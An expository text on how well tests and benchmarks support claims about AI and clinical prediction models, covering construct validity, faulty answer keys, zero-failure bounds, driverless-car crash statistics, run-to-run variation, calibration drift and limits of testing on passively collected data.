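Developers usually support claims about language models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark creators justify their claims about what the scores measure. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for language model benchmarks and found 2,189 candidates. A language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

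About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 39 per cent took at least some of their questions from convenient sources, which can distort a score in ways that are easy to overlook. For instance, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

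These counts also have weaknesses. Most papers had one main reviewer. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement had a kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The review omits benchmarks that AI companies release without a conference paper. It mostly records what authors wrote, so a benchmark whose authors never argued for its validity may still measure the right thing.

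In their review, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They doubt its validity only when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. They also note that models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in the training data. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coached pupils, arguing that a test is a poor measure of intellectual ability if coaching raises pupils' scores without improving their schoolwork.

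In a follow-up study of the scores themselves, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. They reasoned, much as in the anxiety example, that two benchmarks of the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and that benchmarks of different concepts should agree less.

Benchmarks that test the same concept should agree more with each other than with benchmarks of other concepts, but often they didn't. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring method predicted agreement better than sharing a concept did, especially when another language model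 did the scoring.

BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, but its scores may partly reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A company that improves its model's reasoning could therefore report progress on bias even if the model's bias has not decreased.

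The overlap between knowledge and reasoning is weaker evidence of a fault. Shoe size and vocabulary both increase as children get older, but they are different properties. Larger and better-trained models may similarly be better at almost everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. They also point out that "bias" may cover several different properties, in which case two good benchmarks could disagree. Their method did detect a real distinction where one was expected, because models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

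Outsiders will often lack the information to repeat such checks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected public results for 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation they looked for. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even a test of the right property gives misleading scores if its reference standard is wrong. Van Calster and colleagues report a study in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52 images, while one radiologist dissented on 24, two on 13 and three on 11. Kappa for pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, with a median of 0.59. If the majority label on each image became the answer key, the average radiologist would score 88 per cent against it, even though each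 radiologist's own labels counted towards the majority. A model had flagged half of these images as pneumonia, so the mix may not be typical of a hospital's daily work.

Wrong answer keys also affect questions that have a definite answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and human experts to check the answers to the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the rest depended on interpretation. Someone who knew every correct answer would therefore lose about 30 per cent of the marks on these questions.

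The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the errors partly to the review process, in which reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Ríos also blames the rule for selecting questions, which favoured those that leading models got wrong. Such a rule raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 1,000 draft questions include 50 with a wrong official answer, and that models answer 80 per cent of the sound questions correctly but never give the wrong official answer to a faulty one. Discarding every question on which the models match the official answer leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 per cent.

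The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the benchmark, later found an error rate of 18 per cent in their own check. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted chemistry and biology questions.

The effect of a faulty key is easiest to calculate for yes-or-no labels. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time, the key is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

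0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

| System | How often it is right | How often it agrees with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors unrelated to the key's | 95% | 86% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the key's errors | 90% | 100% |

The system that is wrong most often can get the best score. This could happen with an infection model trained on doctors' diagnoses and tested against them, because the test would mark the model correct whenever it missed an infection that the doctors had also missed.

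Knowing how often the key is wrong isn't enough to correct the score. Suppose the key is right on 90 of 100 cases, and the system agrees with the key on 86 of the 100. On each of the other 14, either the system or the key must be right. If the system is right on 10 of the 14, the most that the key's ten errors allow, it is right 96 times. If it is right on none of them, it shares all ten of the key's errors and is right only 76 times. A score of 86 is consistent with both results and with others between them, so the system's true accuracy is non-identifiable in the same way that diligence was.

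A system can still come to deserve more trust than the labels first used to test it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people originally judged heat by touch, and that a column of mercury was interesting only because its height roughly matched their judgments. But different observers agreed on a thermometer's reading, and the readings showed that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same temperature. Later, a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touching the object. An infection model could likewise come to deserve more trust than the doctors' diagnoses if it predicted blood culture results and patients' later illnesses better than the diagnoses did.

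The hospital can apply a second standard, such as a blood culture or a panel of specialists who haven't seen the model's output, to some of the cases. A panel needs to review a random sample of the cases on which the model and the key agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Reviewing only the disagreements would save money, but a model that copies the key's errors never disagrees with it, so the panel would have nothing to review and the score would stay at 100 per cent.

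## How much a finite number of tests can show

Once the hospital has decided what to measure and has an answer key it trusts, it still has to decide how many cases to test. Suppose a pharmacist picks 100 past patients at random, runs each record through the assistant, checks the dose and finds no mistakes. The assistant may never make a mistake, or it may make them too rarely for 100 records to reveal one. She can calculate how high its failure rate could plausibly be.

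### The zero-failure bound

If the assistant gets a proportion *p* of cases wrong, it passes a randomly chosen case with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant that fails one case in ten would pass 100 in a row about three times in 100,000 attempts, so the pharmacist can rule that rate out. She can't rule out a failure rate of one in 100, because an assistant with that rate would pass all 100 cases 37 per cent of the time.

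By convention, statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean tests, the limit is therefore about 3 per cent.

If one test fails, the pharmacist has to ask how often a system with failure rate *p* would produce either no failures or one. The equation becomes

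(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and *p* is about 4.7/*n*. Two failures raise the limit to about 6.3/*n* and three to about 7.8/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Suppose the pharmacist had planned 299 tests, hoping to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, and one dose was wrong. Her best estimate of the rate would be a third of 1 per cent, but the upper limit would be 1.6 per cent, so she could not conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent.

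The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, at most 5 per cent of such test series would contain no failures. A series of 299 tests without a failure is therefore a severe test, in Mayo's sense, of the claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this assistant's failure rate is below 1 per cent, because that probability also depends on what there was reason to believe about the assistant before testing.

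### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample from the target distribution, which is often false. It also assumes that the pharmacist recognises every failure. If she notices only half of the wrong doses, the limit after a test with no observed failures is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

The tester must also have fixed the number of tests in advance and reported every attempt. A system that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If its supplier quietly runs 14 such series, each with fresh cases, the chance that at least one has no failures is 51 per cent. The hospital would see only the series without failures, which would look like good evidence.

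Test cases can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the pharmacist's 3,000 test doses come from 100 patients, with 30 daily doses each. If the assistant misreads something in one patient's record, it may get all 30 doses wrong. In the extreme case where a patient's doses are always all right or all wrong, she has only 100 independent tests, and the limit is about 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Real data usually fall between this extreme and full independence. When cases come in equal groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to estimate the equivalent number of independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 doses are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the limit is about 0.4 per cent. The formula strictly describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a record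 with no failures.

Finally, the system in use has to be the one that the pharmacist tested. If the supplier updates the model, she has no clean tests of the new version, however many she has of the old one. Repeating all the tests after every small change would be very expensive. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes tying each piece of evidence to a particular configuration, including the model's instructions, tools and data, and giving it an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A change would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed component. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has shown that the method works. The method also requires knowing which evidence depends on which component, which is hard for a learned model because retraining it on new examples can change its behaviour on any input.

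### Failure rates too low to test

The number of tests needed grows as the acceptable failure rate shrinks, and for some uses it becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined software that controls aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. Designers had traditionally required a probability of failure as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets the requirement would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

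Butler and Finelli consider several ways around this problem, including running the tests faster than real time, which helps when a system is used rarely. If software received one input a month and could process it in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect the first failure. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up this way. The method suits the hospital assistant better, because it handles far fewer cases and a computer could run millions of them overnight. But someone or something also has to check whether each answer is right. A second program can check three million doses against the formula, but if a doctor needed ten minutes to read each care plan, three million plans would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years.

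Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the trend in the failure rate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after they removed six. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough for an aircraft. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

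Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than it would predict. Programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required for aircraft. Butler and Finelli describe versions that fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

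Bev Littlewood, of City University in London, agrees, writing in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's 1993 work on the same limitation in software that needs ultra-high dependability. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing while recognising that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

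A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can learn that from testing alone. Most of the support for that claim must come from elsewhere, as Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that some software fails once in a billion hours or once in a million, and they run it for 10,000 hours without a failure. Software with the lower failure rate would almost certainly survive that long, but software with the higher rate would also have a 99 per cent chance of doing so. The engineers' confidence in the lower rate therefore rises only from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure after the test, they must have been almost 99 per cent sure before it.

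The same test is decisive when the bad software is much worse. If it failed once in 1,000 hours, it would survive 10,000 hours only about five times in 100,000, and a clean run would raise the engineers' belief from 50 per cent to 99.995 per cent. Tests can therefore screen out poor software with relatively little testing, but confidence in extreme reliability has to come from other evidence, such as a proof, an inspection of the design or the long record of a very similar product. Such evidence is harder to get for a learned model, because no programmer wrote its decision rule for an inspector to read. Butler and Finelli conclude that people who want to use computers where lives depend on them must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up measuring compliance by experiment, and they find neither option appealing.

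### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are easier to test than aircraft software because the standard they have to meet, set by human drivers, is much lower. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no more deadly. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

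Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven almost that far by the end of June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company has for the first time expressed the difference as a number of crashes avoided. The crash counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

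| Type of crash | Driverless cars | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |

Chance can't explain these differences. Even for serious-injury crashes, of which there were only three, the multiplier for three failures gives an upper limit of 7.8 / 271.3, or about 0.03 crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, seven times as high.

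An unfair comparison could still mislead, however many miles the cars drive. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Because people don't report every crash to the police, the company raises the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The injury result therefore looks solid for these streets, but it may not hold on freeways or in snow.

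A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provides independent support. It looked at a broader category of crashes, those serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered four markets from 2021 to 2024. In one of them, Austin, the driverless cars had the higher rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

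There is no good comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers for the slightest collisions. Waymo has to report contacts that a human driver might never mention, and in 41 per cent of the reported collisions it analysed, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. The company says nobody can reliably estimate the equivalent figure for human drivers. More driving by Waymo's cars would not help, because the missing data are about human drivers.

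Deaths pose the opposite problem, because they are recorded but rare. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so only a record of no deaths would come close to showing that a fleet was safer at the usual 95 per cent standard. A fleet that was 80 per cent safer could expect 0.6 deaths over that distance and would have only a 55 per cent chance of having none, so a test of this length would miss that very large improvement almost half the time. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it counts them among serious crashes instead of reporting them separately. Its researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent in the role of the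 other driver. This is useful prior evidence, but its value depends on how faithfully the simulation represents the road.

The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles by version would weaken each comparison, and it assesses each new release by other methods before putting it on the road. Suppose a new release had driven five million miles without a serious crash. The upper limit on its serious crash rate would be 0.6 per million miles, almost three times the human rate. It would take about 14 million such miles to show from the release's own driving alone that it was no worse than people, and by then the company might well have replaced it. Anyone who trusts the release earlier is relying on its similarity to older versions and on the company's checks.

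### Systems that vary from run to run

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. One run per question is therefore a small sample of the model's behaviour on that question. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes models that looked safe when testers ran each prompt only a few times. More runs of the same prompts exposed failures in many more categories of risk and changed how the models compared.

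In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family pose the same task with different names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The usual score is the share of runs that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculate a stricter score, the probability that four runs drawn at random from the six are all correct. This is the number of ways to choose four correct runs divided by the 15 ways to choose any four. A model that is right five times out of six gets 83 per cent on the usual score but only 5/15, or 33 per cent, on the stricter one. Multiplying the stricter scores for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16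 answers are right. Unlike Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, this measure gives a model no credit for being wrong every time.

The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single tries right, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86 per cent of families. The single-try average can't show this difference because it depends on the number of failures, not on how they are spread across families. Three imaginary models, each right on 97 per cent of single tries, show how much that spread matters.

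| Where the failures fall | One try | Same question four times | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always fails 3% of families | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| It always fails 3% of questions, scattered among families | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| It fails 3% of runs on every question | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| Average of the five best real models | 97% | 96% | 86% |

The best real models are closest to the second pattern. Their scores fell by little more than one percentage point when they had to answer the same question correctly four times, and by nearly ten when they also had to answer all four versions correctly. Most of their failures are therefore blind spots, which a tester could miss however many times they repeated one version of a question. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model never got right and half to variation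 between runs. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) likewise treats repeating a prompt and slightly changing it as tests of different things.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If an assistant errs at random, the hospital can run it three times and take the majority answer. Repetition doesn't help with a question the assistant always gets wrong. A second supplier's model may not help either, because separately built systems can share a weakness, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together accounted for 11.

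Test results also depend on a model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from its highest setting to low, its one-try score fell only from 98 to 95 per cent, but its score for getting whole families right fell from 92 to 74 per cent. A hospital that tested the model at the highest setting and then used the cheaper low setting would be relying on evidence about a different system.

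Repeated runs are not a substitute for more questions. Six runs of 544 questions give 3,264 answers per model. If these were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on GPT-6.2 Astra's one-try score would be about half a percentage point. The published margin is 1.5 points, because answers to the same question, and to a lesser extent to questions in the same family, tend to be right or wrong together. Six runs also show little about any single question. By the zero-failure bound, a model that answers a question correctly six times out of six could still fail on it up to 39 per cent of the time.

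The scores don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their screening models had failed. People working without tools answered the original question in each family correctly 91 per cent of the time, but each person tried a question only once. Nobody knows how many people would get all 16 answers right, so the benchmark shows that models are inconsistent on easy tasks, but not that people are more consistent.

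The right measure for the hospital depends on the consequences of a failure. If a doctor reads every care plan and can ask for another, the one-try average is a fair guide to how often she will need to ask. If the assistant sets a patient's dose 16 times during a stay and nobody checks, the relevant measure is the chance that all 16 doses are right.

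## Whether test results carry over to actual use

The pharmacist's calculated limits apply to the ward only if her test cases resemble the patients the assistant will be used for there. External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for people, places, times and tasks other than those in the test. Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can establish it once and for all for a clinical prediction model, a formula or program that estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. Their reasons are that patients differ between hospitals, staff measure things in different ways, and both the patients and the measurement methods change over time. These reasons are more specific than Hume's problem, which applies to every inference from experience.

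### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

The c-statistic measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed an infection than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match actual outcomes. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a score of 20 per cent will develop an infection.

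A model can rank patients well but estimate their risks badly, or the reverse. If a supplier accidentally halved every score, the ranking and the c-statistic would stay the same, but the model would predict only half as many infections as occurred. Such errors matter whenever people act on a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10 per cent. If the model overestimates risk, the doctor will perform many unnecessary biopsies, however well the model ranks the patients.

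### Different patients, different measurements

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built a model to predict which hospital patients with the disease would die. Others later tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average age in these groups ranged from 45 to 71, and the model's results varied even more.

| Measure | Perfect model | Average result | Range to expect in a new group |
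|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Deaths for every 100 predicted | 100 | 65 | 23 to 189 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The last column gives 95 per cent prediction intervals, which estimate where the result for a new group of patients would fall 95 times out of 100. A hospital that adopted this model because of its average results might find that it predicted four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme. If the slope were 0.5 and the model put one patient's odds of dying at nine times another's, the real ratio would be about three, the square root of nine.

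A model's score can fall in a new place because the patients there are more alike, even if the model is as sound as before. Similar patients are harder to rank by risk, which lowers the c-statistic. In a study of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, the median c-statistic was 0.76 on the developers' own data and 0.64 on new data. The new patients came from clinical trials, which often select similar people, and Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to this similarity.

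Hospitals also take measurements differently. The c-statistic of the hip-fracture model described earlier fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when researchers matched patients and scanning details, so the model could lose much of its apparent predictive ability at a hospital that scans everyone on one machine.

A model's inputs can also depend on who records them. In a study of ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether their patients were using hormonal therapy. The recorded share of users ranged from none to about 20 per cent, depending on the clinician. A later survey found that some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this answer as an input could therefore give the same woman different risks depending on who asked her. Better measurement doesn't necessarily help. If the training data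 included only the obvious cases, a clinician who records every case will give the model inputs that differ from those it was trained on.

### Change over time, and changes the model causes

EuroSCORE is a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1 per cent of patients died and the model predicted 5.6 per cent. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8 per cent while the average prediction had risen to 7.6 per cent, so the predicted rate had grown from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. The patients had become older, which raised their predicted risk, while surgery and anaesthesia had improved.

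A gradual loss of accuracy like this is called drift. It did not show in the c-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients and stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. Because the ranking was still good, multiplying every prediction by 2.8/7.6, or about 0.37, could have corrected much of the error. The average prediction would then have been right, at least until practice changed again.

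A model's predictions can also stop matching outcomes because staff act on them. Suppose 100 patients on the ward each have an infection score of 30 per cent. The nurses respond by starting antibiotics early, which prevents 20 of the 30 expected infections. Only ten patients fall ill, so the score looks three times too high, although 30 would have fallen ill without the early treatment. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody ever observes what would have happened without the intervention. If the supplier retrains the model on the new records, similar patients will score 10 per cent. The nurses may then stop treating them early, and the infection rate will return to 30 per cent.

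The opposite can happen when doctors withdraw treatment from patients because a model predicts they will die. More of those patients will then die, and the model will look accurate. The hospital therefore needs to know which treatment a predicted risk is based on.

### What local testing can settle

Rykiel's reply to the earth scientists applies here too. If validating a model means showing that it is fit for a stated use, a hospital can validate the infection score for its own wards this winter. Similarly, Van Calster and colleagues accept that when a precise study finds predicted and actual risks in close agreement, the predictions were appropriate in that setting. They reject claims of validity that specify no place or date. Even a model that had recently done well in tens of varied locations, they say, would not be guaranteed to succeed in the next one. That is true, but medicines that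 have worked in many places carry no such guarantee either.

How much performance varies also depends on the model. In a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries, c-statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. These differences are small compared with the COVID-19 model's. A buyer can learn a good deal from studies at many sites if they report the spread of results as well as the average.

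Before adopting a model, a hospital should test it on its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such a study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If the model predicts an infection that 5 per cent of patients develop, the study needs at least 2,000 to 4,000 patients. The hospital should then keep comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model predicts 50 infections a month among 1,000 patients. If only 35 occur in one month, the difference might be chance, but if only 210 occur over six months, when the model predicted 300, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. A ward with a tenth as many patients would need five years to collect the same evidence.

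Even a clear shortfall could have several causes. The winter may have been mild, doctors may have missed infections, or the nurses' early antibiotics may be working. To tell these apart, the hospital could compare wards that see the score with similar wards that don't.

Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, agree that validation should be ongoing, but worry more that it often stops early. They distinguish evidence that a model is accurate, evidence that it works elsewhere, and evidence that using it helps patients. Their example is PHREND, certified software developed from a German registry to predict which therapy a person with multiple sclerosis should switch to. They and their colleagues built a model by the same method, and it gave similar results on a large French dataset, but nobody yet knows whether patients do better when doctors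 follow PHREND's suggestions.

A proposed trial would randomly assign groups of patients to PHREND or to standard care. If treatment now succeeds for 65 per cent of patients, detecting an improvement to 70 per cent would take 1,380 patients in each arm and about four years. That estimate may be too low. It is almost the same as the standard calculation gives for patients randomised one by one, but patients at the same practice tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 patients per practice and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, each arm would need about 1,900. Treatments for multiple sclerosis also change quickly, so by the time the trial ended, its results might apply to therapies that doctors no longer prefer.

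Recent reviews support the complaint that such work is scarce. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* estimates that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing such models by 2024, and calls for a shift to evaluating existing ones. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* examined seven models for patients with an infection related to peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. Only one had been externally validated under the review's strict definition, and nobody had tested any of the seven on new patients as they arrived or measured how using the model affected patients. *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy* found that most models still ranked patients adequately in new data. Few studies had checked calibration in new data, and in those few it was poor, much as with EuroSCORE.

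### When the data cover only part of the world

A hospital can test the infection score locally because it can record what happens to each new patient. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) studies systems whose developers lack such access to the cases they care about. The developers of a film website, for example, may want to predict what every user would think of every film, but they have ratings only for films that people chose to watch, often because an earlier version of the website recommended them. Nickel calls this passive data collection. In active collection, the developers choose the cases themselves, ideally at random from the target distribution.

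Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Every cell has a true rating, but the developers have seen only a few. A possible world is any way of filling the whole table that agrees with the observed ratings and with the developers' assumptions about taste. The model's true error in a given world is its average error over all the cells, and the developers have to estimate it from the ratings they have. Nickel calls a setting (ε, δ)-test-valid if, for at least one model,

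P(|θ − L| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the estimated error, L is the true error and the probability is taken over the possible worlds. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the estimate must be within 0.1 of the true error in at least 95 per cent of possible worlds. The definition is lenient, because one model that meets it is enough. A setting is invalid only if every possible model fails.

If the developers assumed nothing about taste, the empty cells could contain anything. Nickel therefore allows them to assume a pattern in which each film has *k* traits, each user has *k* matching tastes, and

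rating = taste₁ × trait₁ + … + tasteₖ × traitₖ

The smallest *k* that works is the rank of the table, and a higher rank means a more complicated world. Suppose there are two traits, humour and violence, and Anna has rated only one film, a comedy with humour 1 and violence 0. She gave it 4, so her taste for humour is 4. Her taste for violence could be anything, and so could her rating of a film that has both. If she also rated one violent film, we could work out her taste for violence and predict her rating of the film with both traits.

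In general, determining a user's *k* tastes takes at least *k* ratings by that user, and determining a film's traits takes at least *k* ratings of that film. Nickel removes every user and film with fewer than *k* ratings, along with their ratings, and repeats this until every remaining user and film has at least *k*. What remains is the *k*-core. Nickel proves that if the *k*-core excludes any user or film, and the data do not come from the target distribution, the probability in the definition is zero for every model, however large an error ε allows.

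Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by re-weighting it. Suppose a hospital's test set has 900 day patients, with errors in 2 per cent of cases, and 100 night patients, with errors in 10 per cent. The overall error rate is 2.8 per cent. If half of real patients come at night, weighting the two groups equally corrects this to 6 per cent. But if the test set had no night patients, there would be no night results to give more weight to. Nickel's result covers re-weighting and every other way of calculating an estimate from the observed ratings. All the possible worlds contain the same observed ratings, so a given model gets the same estimate in each, but its true error differs between them. No single number can be close to all those errors.

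Most users fall outside the *k*-core when tastes are complicated, because the number of ratings per user is heavy-tailed, with a few people rating thousands of films and most rating only a handful. Nickel assumes that the share of users with more than *k* ratings falls roughly as a negative power of *k*. With figures chosen to match Book Crossing, a well-known set of book ratings, that share is (8/*k*)^2.38.

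| Rank of the table (*k*) | Users with enough ratings for a valid test |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

Collecting more ratings in the same way would help very slowly, because most of them would go to films that already have many. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million items, it would take at least 2 × 10²¹ more ratings on average for a randomly chosen item to receive one.

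Nickel also ran an experiment on MovieLens 100k, a set of 100,000 film ratings long used to compare recommender systems. He filled in the table in 100 different ways, each with a rank of about 50 and each matching the observed ratings almost exactly. On the missing ratings, the median difference between two versions was 23 to 49 per cent of the full rating range, depending on the pair, or roughly one to two stars on a scale of one to five. The gaps also fell unevenly across users. If the true rank were 60, a test could be valid for 67 per cent of technicians but only 14 per cent of homemakers.

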